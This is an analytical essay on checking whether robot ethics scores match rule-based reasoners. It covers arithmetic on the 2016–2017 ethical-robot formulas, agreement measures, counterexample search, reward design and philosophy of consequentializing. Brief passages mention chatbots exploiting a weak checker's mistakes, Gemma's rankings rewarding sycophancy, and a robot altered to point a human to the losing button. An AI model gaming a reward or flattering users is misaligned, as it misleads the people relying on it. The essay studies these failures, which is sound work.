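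The first experiment shows that the robot protects itself when nothing more important is at stake. The others each show one law overriding another: obedience over the robot's safety, the human's safety over the robot's, and the human's safety over obedience.

The 2016 paper also describes a control for the fourth experiment. The researchers made the human's destination safe and the robot's dangerous, but changed nothing else. The robot let the human walk on and obeyed its order to go to the dangerous table. A robot that blocked every moving human would have passed the fourth experiment but failed this one.

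### A case the experiments left out

The fourth experiment does rule out a minus sign. If the robot obeys, the human walks all the way to the dangerous table, and the option scores 0.08. Stopping the human means disregarding the order, so with a minus sign even a robot in no danger would score 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75. The robot would therefore have let the human walk into danger. Stopping the human scores up to 0.75 with a plus sign and up to 0.25 with multiplication, so it beats obeying in both cases (author's own arithmetic).

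The 0.2 margin raises another doubt, because the robot abandons its order only if the best option beats the next best by that much. With a multiplication sign, the rescue beats obeying by at most 0.17, so the robot would not switch. Even with a plus sign, two interception points that leave the robot 0.5 metres and 1 metre from danger score within 0.08 of each other (author's own arithmetic), so the robot would still carry on with its order. The 2016 paper compared the highest score with the lowest instead, and the 2017 program presumably did the same, since the rescues worked.

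Now suppose the human has given the robot an order. If the robot obeys, it happens to cross the human's path and stops the human 0.3 metres from danger. If it disobeys, it can stop the human 0.5 metres from danger, but has to stand 0.3 metres from danger itself.

| Option | Human from danger | Robot from danger | Score with minus | Score with plus | Score with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.3 m | any | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
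| Disobey | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | −1.13 | 0.37 | −0.13 |

Obeying scores higher than disobeying whichever symbol is right, even though only obeying leaves the human in danger by the formula's own standard. This ranking contradicts the First Law. It comes from the author's own calculation, and none of the four experiments included such a case. In the real arena, collision avoidance would have stopped the human half a metre from the table. But the robot decides from simulated distances, and its simulation doesn't include that stop.

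The two branches of the formula produce overlapping scores. An option that leaves the human in danger can score from 0.08 to 0.75. With a plus sign, an option that keeps the human safe but disregards an order scores between −0.17 and 0.75, depending on how safe the robot is. The robot's safety can therefore outweigh the human's, which the formula was supposed to prevent. The next table shows how far from danger the robot must be for a rescue to outscore an option that leaves the human in danger (author's own arithmetic).

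| Where the human ends up without the rescue | Robot's distance needed, with plus | Robot's distance needed, with times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m from danger | more than 0.18 m | more than 0.41 m |
| 0.1 m | more than 0.22 m | more than 0.51 m |
| 0.2 m | more than 0.30 m | no distance is enough |
| 0.3 m | more than 0.44 m | no distance is enough |
| 0.35 m | more than 0.64 m | no distance is enough |

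In the fourth experiment, the human was heading straight for the danger, which is the easiest case for the formula. A human who was going to stop just short of the danger would have been a harder test.

The 2016 formula gets this case right. When there is an order, it uses only the human's safety value, so disobeying scores 0.92 and obeying 0.62. Without an order, it adds the robot's safety value if the human is safe, and an option that endangers the human always scores lower than one that keeps the human safe (author's own arithmetic). The formula has no term for obedience and relies on the robot to keep following its order unless the ethical layer intervenes. The new term made obedience explicit but introduced the error. After any change to a score, a designer should therefore repeat the tests that the old version passed and add new ones for anything the change could have affected.

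### Measuring agreement

Measuring how well the formula follows the laws requires first writing the laws as a reasoner. A charitable version uses strict priority and the formula's own standard of safety. The human's distance from danger comes first, and 36 centimetres or more counts as good enough. Obedience comes second, and the robot's distance from danger comes third.

The simplest measure is *agreement on choices*, the share of situations in which the score and the reasoner pick the same option. *Agreement on rankings* is the share of pairs of options that they put in the same order. Statisticians often report ranking agreement as *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

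The two measures can give very different results. If the score swaps the best two of 100 options and orders the rest correctly, it agrees with the reasoner on 4,949 of 4,950 pairs but ranks the wrong option first. In the opening example with the scores 3, 1 and 2, the choice was right but one of the three pairs was wrong, which gives a tau of 1/3 (author's own arithmetic). Ties need separate counts, because separating two options the reasoner treats as equal does less harm than reversing a verdict.

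Both measures depend on the test cases. Suppose an order is in force and a tester generates random pairs of options. Each option has an even chance of obeying, and the human's and the robot's distances from danger are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 metres. The 2017 formula then agrees with the reasoner about this often (author's own arithmetic):

| Symbol before 0.75 | All pairs | Pairs where only one option keeps the human safe, and it disobeys |
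|---|---|---|
| Plus | 99% | 89% |
| Times | 93% | 33% |
| Minus | 89% | 0% |

Even the version with a minus sign, which would have abandoned the human in the fourth experiment, scores fairly well on average across all pairs. It fails on every pair where the First Law conflicts with an order, but these make up only about a tenth of the total. Reporting each kind of conflict separately would immediately reveal this failure, which is hardly noticeable in the overall average.

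Other sign errors are easier to catch. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a robot that helps a human play a game with two buttons. Only the robot has the information about which button wins. If the human walks towards the wrong button, the robot points to the right one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that calculates how desirable an outcome is. One change made the robot go to the winning button itself, blocking the human. Another, which amounts to putting a minus sign in front of the human's result, made it point the human to the losing button. A minus sign in front of a whole score reverses every strict ranking, so almost any test would reveal it. A test can catch an error in the sign before 0.75 only if it includes cases where that sign matters.

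The number of tests matters too. If a robot passes all five of five independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 successes in a row, the limit is about 0.3% (author's own arithmetic). These limits apply only to situations like the ones in the test. A thousand repeats of the fourth experiment would not show how the robot treats a human who stops 30 centimetres short of the danger.

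### How serious each disagreement is

A count of errors treats every disagreement as equally bad. Sending the robot to a spot where it is one centimetre less safe counts as one error, the same as leaving a person to walk into a hazard.

Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose a form of *conformance testing*, which checks whether a system's behaviour stays close enough to a model of how it should behave. The tester gives each action a value, and the machine passes if the action it took is worth at most a tolerance, ε, less than the ideal action. For a model based on consequences, the same comparison applies to whole sequences of actions and their effects. For virtue ethics, the model is a "robotic saint", a set of exemplary responses. Each of the machine's responses must be close to one of the saint's, and vice versa. The paper is an initial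 proposal and reports no experiments.

Their example is a driverless car with an ambulance behind it. Failing to give way scores −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, it scores 0.5 less than the ideal action and fails. If the car could give way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance is the ideal action, so the car passes. The car fails in the first case only if the tolerance is less than 0.5 (author's own arithmetic).

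Using ε requires a scale of values, but a rule-based reasoner supplies only rankings. The score under test can't supply the scale, since a score that undervalues human safety would also understate how bad its own errors are. It is safer to record which rule decided the reasoner's verdict and how much worse the score's choice does on that rule's metric. The case above would then count as a First Law error of 20 centimetres, or 6 centimetres if everything beyond 36 centimetres counts as good enough. The designer can also set a different tolerance for each rule, which a single ε does not allow. For example, a designer might accept a few errors on the robot's own safety but none on the human's.

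### Choosing cases that are likely to fail

It makes sense to search for disagreements, starting with cases near the rules' boundaries. For the 2017 formula, these are human distances of 35 and 37 centimetres, with and without an order, and with the robot close to danger and far from it. At 35 centimetres, a disobedient rescue with a plus sign already loses if the robot stands 60 centimetres from danger. Exact ties are boundary cases too. If every option lets the human reach the dangerous table, all of them score 0.08, although the obedient option still ranks first under the Second Law.

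Akintunde and colleagues propose generating test cases with an automated search for scenarios in which the machine clearly violates the ethical model and for dilemmas, where the available actions have similar ethical status and small errors in the model matter most. They suggest measuring how varied the scenarios are and whether they cover every pairwise choice between conflicting actions. In their example, the test set would weigh giving way to the ambulance against each of damaging a car, hitting a kerb and hitting a road user. People with a stake in the system then review some of the passes and failures, and any verdict they reject becomes a counterexample to the ethical model itself.

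A *counterexample search* looks for two options in the same situation where the reasoner prefers the first and the score prefers the second. The search can maximise either the gap in scores or the harm the error would do, and the results may differ. With a plus sign, the largest gap in the 2017 formula is about 0.92, which occurs when an obedient option leaves the human just inside the 36-centimetre boundary and the only alternative puts the robot right next to the danger. The most harmful error occurs in a different case, where the human walks all the way to the dangerous table because a rescue would have put the robot within 18 centimetres of it (author's own arithmetic).

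Random sampling finds such cases slowly. The plus version disagrees with the reasoner on about 1.1% of the random pairs described earlier, so a test of 100 pairs has about a 32% chance of missing the problem (this report's calculation). The designer can also use the search to repair the score, by adding each counterexample to the choices that the score has to reproduce, adjusting the score and searching again. If the search keeps finding new counterexamples of the same kind, the score probably needs a different form.

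### Proof for simple scores

A failed search doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples. For a simple score, though, the designer can often prove it by comparing ranges. The 2017 formula is simple enough to repair and prove in this way. Suppose the robot rounds the human's distance from danger to the nearest centimetre and uses this score instead:

- If the human is at least 36 centimetres from danger, the score is 2 + the order value + the robot's safety value.
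- Otherwise, the score is the human's safety value + 0.002 × (the order value + the robot's safety value).

The proof has four steps, one for each way in which two options can differ:

1. An option that keeps the human safe scores at least 1.07, and one that doesn't scores at most 0.74. Safe options therefore always win.
2. If neither option keeps the human safe, each extra centimetre of distance adds at least 0.0073. The order and the robot's safety together can change the score by at most 0.0059, so the human's distance decides.
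3. If two options are equal for the human, obeying instead of disobeying raises the order value by 2. The robot's safety value can change by less than 1, so the order decides.
4. If the options are also equal on the order, only the robot's safety value is left, and it rises with the robot's distance.

The score therefore ranks every pair of options as the reasoner does, provided the reasoner uses the same rounded distance (author's own reasoning). The designer would have to remove the 0.2 margin, because it would make the robot ignore the small terms that break ties. The designer could instead require an option to score highest for a few consecutive cycles before the robot switches to it.

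For longer formulas, a program called a constraint solver can look for a counterexample. Within each branch, the 2017 score is a sum, so the conditions "the reasoner ranks x above y" and "the score ranks y above x" become simple inequalities. The solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Scores with many metrics and complicated curves can be too slow to check this way. As with the 2019 robot's model check, a proof covers only the comparison between options, not the simulation.

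### Why a search finds the score's mistakes

High average agreement with the reasoner is least reassuring when a search will use the score. Suppose a score is right about 99.9% of options but overrates the other 0.1% so much that they rank above every option it judges correctly. If the search examines n independent candidates, its chance of meeting at least one overrated option is 1 − 0.999ⁿ (author's own arithmetic).

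| Candidates examined | Chance of meeting at least one overrated option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The search picks whichever option scores highest, so it picks an overrated option whenever there is one among the candidates. A score that is wrong about one option in 1,000 can give the wrong answer in 63% of searches over 1,000 candidates. A more thorough search makes such errors more likely. The chatbots that learned to exploit a weak checker's mistakes show the same effect in training.

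Underrating options does less damage than overrating them. If the score underrates 0.1% of options, the search result changes only when the best option is one of them. In a search over 1,000 candidates, the chance of that is about 0.1% if the errors are unrelated to quality.

In practice, the candidates are rarely independent. A method such as Bayesian optimisation moves towards regions that score well, so it may find options that the score overrates far more often than random sampling would. The most useful test cases are therefore the options that the search returns. The designer can run the search on many situations, have the reasoner compare each returned option with some rivals, and check whether it prefers any of the rivals.

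### Letting the score propose and the reasoner decide

If the reasoner is available when the machine acts, a *two-stage* design can use the score to search many plans and keep a shortlist, then have the reasoner choose from the shortlist. The score makes the search fast, and people can trace the final choice to a rule. If the reasoner's comparisons are transitive, it can pick the best of 20 shortlisted plans with 19 comparisons, no matter how many plans the search examined.

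The score then only has to put the reasoner's top choice somewhere on the shortlist, not first. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose that the reasoner's top choice is not among the options the score overrates, and that the score ranks all the other options correctly. Choosing by the score alone fails 63% of the time. With a shortlist of five, the top choice is left out only if the score overrates at least five options, which has a probability of about 0.4%. With a shortlist of ten, the probability is about one in ten million (author's own arithmetic).

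These figures again assume that errors are independent. If the search has settled in a region that the score overrates, the shortlist may contain only near-copies of one bad plan, and the reasoner can only choose the least bad. The designer can reduce this risk by allowing just one plan from each neighbourhood and always including the plan that does best on the most important metric. For the 2017 robot, that would be the plan that keeps the human farthest from danger, which the faulty formula could otherwise leave out.

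As another safeguard, the evaluation module in the 2016 architecture can request more options if none is satisfactory. It can give each option either a number or a yes or no. Vanderelst and Winfield expected this feedback to matter most for robots with many possible actions, which can't list them all in advance. For example, if a robot is about to open a door into someone, the evaluation could prompt it to consider warning the person first. In a two-stage design, the reasoner could likewise reject an entire shortlist and restart the search elsewhere.

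To test this design, the designer runs the reasoner on every candidate in a set of test situations and records where the score ranks the reasoner's top choice. If that choice never ranks below 12th in 1,000 situations, a shortlist of 20 leaves some room for error.

Rules that depend on which other options are available need more care, because the reasoner evaluates only the shortlist. In the case of the two children, saving one is wrong if the agent could save both for the same sacrifice. If the plan that saves both isn't on the shortlist, the reasoner will wrongly permit saving one (author's own example).

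Some machines don't need a shortlist. The 2017 robot had at most five options, few enough to compare directly by rule, as Bremner and colleagues did with their formally verified ethical layer. The shortlist design doesn't help a learning agent that needs a reward for each step, unless the reasoner also checks the agent's actions after training.

### A small reward that a designer can check completely

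Some scores have so few possible inputs that it's easy to test every case. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward for training a language model to propose scientific research ideas. A second model marks each idea on a nine-item checklist, giving 1 for each item the idea meets and 0 for the rest. Five items are primary goals: the idea should be grounded in existing work, be feasible, state its problem clearly, address risks, and have a method that could test its claim. The four secondary goals are layout, writing, innovation and length.

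The paper calls the reward lexicographic and states that it "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor". The formula is:

- If an idea meets at least four primary goals, its reward is the number of primary goals it meets.
- Otherwise, its reward is the number of all goals it meets.

An idea that meets three primary goals and all four secondary ones gets 3 + 4 = 7. An idea that meets all five primary goals gets only 5, even if it also meets every secondary goal, so the reward ranks the less rigorous idea higher. If the first idea met a fourth primary goal, its reward would fall from 7 to 4 (author's own arithmetic). The first branch is meant to keep secondary goals from diluting the signal once an idea is nearly complete, but it does this by removing the points the idea had already earned for them.

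Only the number of primary goals an idea meets, out of five, and the number of other goals it meets, out of four, matter, so there are 30 possible combinations. They form 375 pairs in which one idea meets more primary goals than the other. The reward puts 70 of these pairs in the wrong order and ties another 55. A plain count of all nine goals does better, putting 45 in the wrong order and tying 40 (author's own arithmetic).

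The trained model improved on most primary goals. After one round of feedback, its ideas met an average of 3.2 of the five primary goals, against 2.7 for the same model without the training (author's own arithmetic, from the paper's results). The share of ideas that kept to the length limits fell from 33% to 18%. The paper attributes the weak results on length and innovation to the priority of the primary goals. But with an average of 3.2, many ideas probably fell into the second branch, where length counts as much as feasibility. This is only a rough inference, because one model marked the ideas during training and another marked the final ideas.

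A true lexical reward is simple here. With 5 points for each primary goal and 1 for each secondary goal, the four secondary goals together are worth less than one primary goal. The idea that meets all five primary goals and no secondary goals gets 25 points, while the one that meets three primary and four secondary goals gets 19. This reward orders all 375 pairs correctly (author's own arithmetic).

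## Whether matching the reasoner's choices is enough

A score can rank every pair of options as the reasoner does and still be open to criticism. It may produce the right verdicts for the wrong reasons, or the reasoner's own verdicts may be wrong. Philosophers have debated the first possibility at length, because some claim that any plausible moral theory amounts to an instruction to bring about the best outcome.

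### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

*Act-consequentialism* holds that an act is right when, and because, no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which traditionally ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain. Other theories forbid certain acts, such as lying or killing, even when they would lead to a better outcome.

To *consequentialize* one of these theories is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts, where an outcome includes the act itself as well as its effects. Douglas Portmore's method in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) is to take whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the theory and make it relevant to how outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies this to the theory that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that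 God wants people to keep the Ten Commandments. In the rewritten theory, outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment rank above those in which the agent breaks one.

Some rules need a more careful ranking of outcomes. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if only the number of broken promises matters, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually answer that the ranking depends on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank breaking one himself as worse than Bert and Carl each breaking one. For a robot, the corresponding metric would count only the robot's own violations.

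A designer who fits a score to a set of rules is consequentializing them, or representing them as a ranking of outcomes, for practical reasons. The philosopher Seth Lazar does the same with his duty-based theory so he can apply decision theory to it when outcomes are uncertain. Neither has to claim that the ranking explains why acts are right.

### Two arguments that cannot both work

Other philosophers make stronger claims. James Dreier argues that the difference between consequentialism and its rivals is empty:

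1. Every plausible rival theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible situation.
2. Two theories that necessarily give the same verdicts are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.
3. Every plausible theory therefore has both a consequentialist and a non-consequentialist form, and the distinction is unimportant.

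Portmore argues instead that rewriting a theory improves it:

1. There is something compelling about the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome.
2. Rival theories give more believable verdicts than utilitarianism, but they give up this idea.
3. A rewritten theory keeps both the idea and the verdicts.
4. It loses nothing equally compelling.
5. The rewritten theory is therefore more attractive than either utilitarianism or the original.

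Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that these arguments are incompatible. If the two versions are the same theory, as Dreier claims, one cannot be more attractive than the other.

Schroeder also doubts the fourth step of Portmore's argument. Someone who thinks acts are right when they follow principles people could agree on may find that idea more compelling than maximising anything. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, attacks the third step. He argues that consequentialism is compelling because it looks only at outcomes and so treats killing and letting die alike. On his view, a ranking that makes killing worse than letting die loses this appeal.

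### Which theories have no consequentialist version

Dreier's first step is also in doubt. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism as the claim that the right acts are exactly those whose outcomes come highest on one complete and transitive ranking, which is the same for everyone. He leaves out any claim about explanation, to make the consequentializer's task as easy as possible. He then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

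- *Agent neutrality*: the same outcomes are permissible whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every situation has at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the second is never right when the first is also available.

A theory that forbids each person from violating rights, even to prevent more violations by others, fails the first condition. A theory with absolute prohibitions fails the second if someone could face a situation where every option violates one of them.

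Brown's example for dominance is a theory in which an outcome is right if it is good enough, meaning that its total well-being is at least 80% of the total in every alternative.

| Outcome | Well-being | If the third option is worth 120 | If the third option is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Right | Right |
| B | 80 | Wrong | Right |

An outcome needs at least 96 to be right with the better third option, but only 80 with the worse one. B then becomes right even though A is still available, which is another case of menu dependence.

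The first condition matters less to a designer than to Brown. He objects that if each agent has a separate ranking, many different sets of rankings give the same verdicts, so no single thing is "the good". A designer needs only one ranking that works for one machine. The other two conditions limit scores as well. Martin Peterson suggests handling dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, in which every option is worse than another and therefore wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a ranking makes sense, but a designer cannot use one either way, because no score can match a cycle.

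*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard theories such as Kant's ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be successfully rewritten as consequentialist theories.

### Same verdicts, different explanations

Even a ranking that matches all of the reasoner's verdicts may get the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt both argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. A ranking that forbids the act because its outcome is bad reverses that explanation.

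Christopher Howard makes a related objection with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Even if both theories forbid the killing, Howard thinks the rewritten theory has to explain this by your reasons to prefer not killing anyone yourself, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that what you owe the victim can explain why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill.

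This reply weakens Howard's objection but does not show which explanation is correct. According to the review of *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore answers that any plausible moral theory will turn out to be a form of act-consequentialism. People who don't already share his view of reasons are unlikely to accept that.

We can tell explanations apart by asking what would change the verdict. Suppose a believer thinks acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. This person agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if the believer became convinced that God willed cruelty, they would have to call cruelty right, and the utilitarian would not.

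Machines can differ in the same way. In a building where the only hazard is the kitchen stove, a score that keeps people away from the kitchen may match rules that keep them away from heat. If somebody then puts a heater in the lounge, the two no longer match (author's own example). Dreier's theories match in every possible situation, whereas a designer usually knows only that a score matches in the situations tested or covered by a proof. The explanation therefore matters more to a designer than to Dreier, because it helps predict what will happen in other situations.

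A single ranking can also hide a moral distinction. Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. The act has a better result than some permissible alternative, but it breaks a constraint. A single ranking that matches the verdicts must place it below every permissible option, so at best it ranks alongside giving slightly too little to charity. The two wrongs seem quite different, and may call for different responses from the people affected. A designer can preserve the difference by recording which constraint an option breaks as well as its score.

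### Reasons that people can inspect and contest

Dennis and Fisher point out that people put up with a satnav that chooses strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. They write that people can learn the reasons for a decision by reading the rules in the design documents, getting an explanation from the machine afterward, or reconstructing the decision from a log.

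A weighted sum with a few metrics can provide some of this. It can show that one plan won because 3 more points of safety outweighed 2 fewer points of privacy. But a patient who objects will want to know why safety has that weight, and sometimes the weight has no moral justification. For example, the weight of 51,642 that reproduced the 2019 robot's priorities depended on the size of the arena and the precision of the measurements. If the patient thinks the robot should have knocked, a designer with rules can add one about knocking, but a designer with only a score might raise the weight on privacy, which would also change decisions unrelated to knocking (author's own reasoning).

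In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) builds an agent that people can correct one reason at a time. In her example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to help. The robot adds this reason to its theory. If two reasons conflict, the judge's feedback can also teach it which has priority. The robot then learns to carry out the rescue through reinforcement learning. Dargasz discusses the criticism that such reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities, which a score handles easily.

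A designer could use the score to make the choice and run the reasoner afterwards to justify it. This would show whether the choice follows the rules, but not how the machine made it. The two-stage design avoids this problem because the reasoner makes the final choice.

Scores also tend to keep whatever their simplest form includes. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of ill health that economists use to compare health programmes. Its basic form doesn't account for how health is distributed between people. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure only for values that had wide support and survived scrutiny. He cited plenty of evidence that most people care about distribution, but left distribution out because some of the evidence conflicted and the reasons were contentious. Schroeder thinks this has probably made real decisions less sensitive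 to distribution. A robot's designer could make the same mistake by adding up the risks to different people and waiting for everyone to agree on a better formula.

### Rawls on strict priority

Even a score that captures all the reasoner's reasons is only as good as those reasons. Many of the rules considered so far give one criterion strict priority over another. John Rawls made the best-known case for such an ordering in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He ranked equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, above equality of opportunity, and both above economic gains. Under this ranking, a society may not trade basic liberties for wealth.

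Rawls argued that people need a way to settle conflicts between principles. If everyone weighs the principles by intuition, people with different intuitions have little basis for resolving their disagreements. A fixed order of principles removes the need to weigh them. Rawls also argued that people who had to choose principles without knowing their own place in society would not risk losing the freedom to follow their deepest convictions in exchange for more money.

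But Rawls doubted that strict priority could be exactly right in general. He thought it might be a useful approximation under special conditions. One is that the higher principles must make limited demands that a society can meet. If the top principle were to maximise happiness, there would always be more to do, and the lower principles would never apply. His ordering of principles also covered a society's main institutions, not everyday choices, and assumed conditions in which people could make real use of their liberties.

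By this standard, the 2019 robot's rules are better with good-enough thresholds than without them. A threshold lets the robot attend to something else once a person is 1.5 metres from danger, whereas without one it could almost always move the person a little farther away.

The main objection to strict priority is that a tiny gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the others. A hospital that put safety strictly first would close its library if that prevented even one minor injury in a century (this report's example). In 1973, H. L. A. Hart objected to the priority Rawls gave liberty, because ordinary laws limit liberties for reasons other than liberty. Libel laws, for example, restrict speech to protect people from harm. Rawls later changed his first principle from the most extensive system of liberties to a "fully adequate" one. This works rather like a good-enough threshold,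 since liberty beyond what is adequate no longer takes priority.

Thresholds answer only part of the objection. When a person is less than 1.5 metres from danger, the robot will still give up everything else to move them from 40 to 41 centimetres away. Frances Kamm suggests putting the limit inside the rule, so that people have an absolute right not to be killed to save fewer than 50 lives, rather than a right not to be killed that gives way when 50 lives are at stake. This keeps the rule absolute, but going from 49 lives to 50 still reverses the verdict.

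Another reply is to give priority only to a few grave matters, such as death and permanent injury, and let everything else be traded off. This seems to be the best defence when outcomes are certain, because no gain on the top criterion is then tiny. But the objection applies again when there are small probabilities of death, as Huemer's cases showed.

### Ross's duties and the need for judgement

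Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), rejected any complete ranking of duties. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it always counts but can be outweighed. He thought the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to help, but that beyond such rough guidance people have to judge each case.

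In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise would give somebody 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would give somebody else 1,001. Ross thought that one extra unit would not justify breaking the promise, but that a much larger difference would. Giving promises strict priority would rule out breaking it even for the larger difference, while simply counting units would favor breaking it for one extra unit. A score that adds 200 units for keeping the promise matches both of Ross's judgments, since breaking it is then better only above 1,200 units (author's own arithmetic). Ross would presumably deny that 200 is the right number for every promise, since a promise to meet for coffee matters less than a promise to a dying friend.

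Rawls would object that this leaves people with no shared method when their judgements differ. Ross thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. But a machine needs some procedure, so a designer who agrees with Ross has to approximate good judgement with rules, weights or examples. The rules are then one approximation rather than the standard, and a score that disagrees with them may be closer to what careful people would decide.

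### Values with no common measure

Joseph Raz challenged the idea that all values can be weighed against each other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he considers a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they don't seem to be exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for the lawyer need not make law the better choice. Raz calls such options *incommensurable*. Reason permits either, and the person has to choose. He also argues that refusing to put a price on some things, such as friendship, can be part of valuing them properly.

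Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but she thinks people can still compare them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, and a series of slightly better sculptors leads from that one to Michelangelo. It seems implausible that one small improvement could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable because they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

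A numerical score can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, so it cannot represent two options as incomparable. Checking that the score matches the reasoner's choices cannot reveal this problem, because the same choices can fit different relations between the options. Brown shows that the verdicts of his 80% theory fit both a ranking on which two outcomes with the same well-being are equal and one on which they are incomparable.

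These views do not rule out scores altogether. Saving a life clearly justifies opening a door without knocking, even if there is no exchange rate between life and privacy. A score is most misleading when the choice is close and the values are very different. One safeguard is to compute the score with a range of defensible weights and ask the people affected whenever the highest-scoring option changes. In the earlier care robot example, the two plans score (4, 5) and (5, 3) for safety and privacy, so the second wins only if safety has more than twice the weight of privacy. If people can reasonably defend weights above and below that ratio, the robot should ask the patient (author's own example).

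### When the score and the rules disagree

Rawls gave the name *reflective equilibrium* to a method for revising moral views. People start with their firmest judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever is less credible given everything else they believe. They continue until their judgements and principles all fit together.

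Portmore uses this method to rank outcomes. Suppose a theory implies that turning your daughter in to the police is morally better than not doing so, but it seems that you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. If better acts must have better outcomes, you have to revise either the theory's verdict or your judgment about which outcome to prefer. Fitting a score to a reasoner, by contrast, changes only the score.

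Suppose a care-home robot follows the 2019 robot's rules, and a resident is standing near a hot stove. The robot can stay with her or carry out an order from someone else. Its score is 10 points for each metre between her and the stove, up to 1.5 metres, plus 5 points for carrying out the order (author's own example and arithmetic, here and below).

| Order | Her distance if the robot stays | Her distance if it goes | Rules | Score |
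|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an inhaler to someone short of breath | 1.4 m | 1.3 m | Stay | Go, by 18 to 14 |
| Take a newspaper to someone who is bored | 0.6 m | 0.2 m | Stay | Go, by 7 to 6 |

A test of agreement would count both cases as errors by the score. But most people would surely want the robot to deliver the inhaler and leave the newspaper until later, so only the newspaper case is evidence against the score, while the inhaler case is evidence against the rules.

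The rules could be wrong about the inhaler for two reasons. The threshold of 1.5 metres may be too high, or the rules may be wrong to treat the inhaler as a mere order when somebody's health depends on it. The designer can vary the case to find out:

- If the robot may also deliver a newspaper when the distances are 1.4 and 1.3 metres, the threshold is too high, because nobody's health depends on a newspaper.
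- If it should deliver the inhaler even when the distances are 0.7 and 0.6 metres, lowering the threshold to 1 metre is not enough. The top rule has to cover the second resident's health too.

Measurements showing that the stove cannot burn anybody a metre away would also support a lower threshold, whatever people feel about the inhaler. After changing the threshold, the designer has to recheck cases that seemed settled, because their verdicts may change too.

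The score needs a separate repair. If an order is worth 3 points instead of 5, the score gives the right answer in both cases in the table. But it would still favour delivering the newspaper, by 5 points to 4, if that left the resident 20 centimetres from the stove instead of 40. The designer would do better to repair the rules first and then find a score that matches the repaired rules.

The importance of a disagreement between the score and the reasoner depends on where the score came from. If a designer fitted it only to the reasoner's choices, it contains no independent moral evidence, and a disagreement only identifies a case to examine. A score based on the judgements of ethicists or patients has some independent authority. Even a fitted score can reveal a faulty reasoner, though. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted Gemma's rankings, for example, the positive weight on sycophancy revealed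 a fault in Gemma's reasoning.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a prejudice can survive the process if it fits with a person's other beliefs, and that different people can reach different views. A designer can reduce these risks by asking a varied group to judge each case before they see the results from the score or the rules, and by recording which judgement led to which change.

Schroeder notes that some philosophers may never reconcile their convictions about outcomes with their convictions about acts. They can still reject the assumption that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Likewise, a designer who keeps finding conflicts that no revision resolves can stop using a single score to make the decision and use it only to search for plans.
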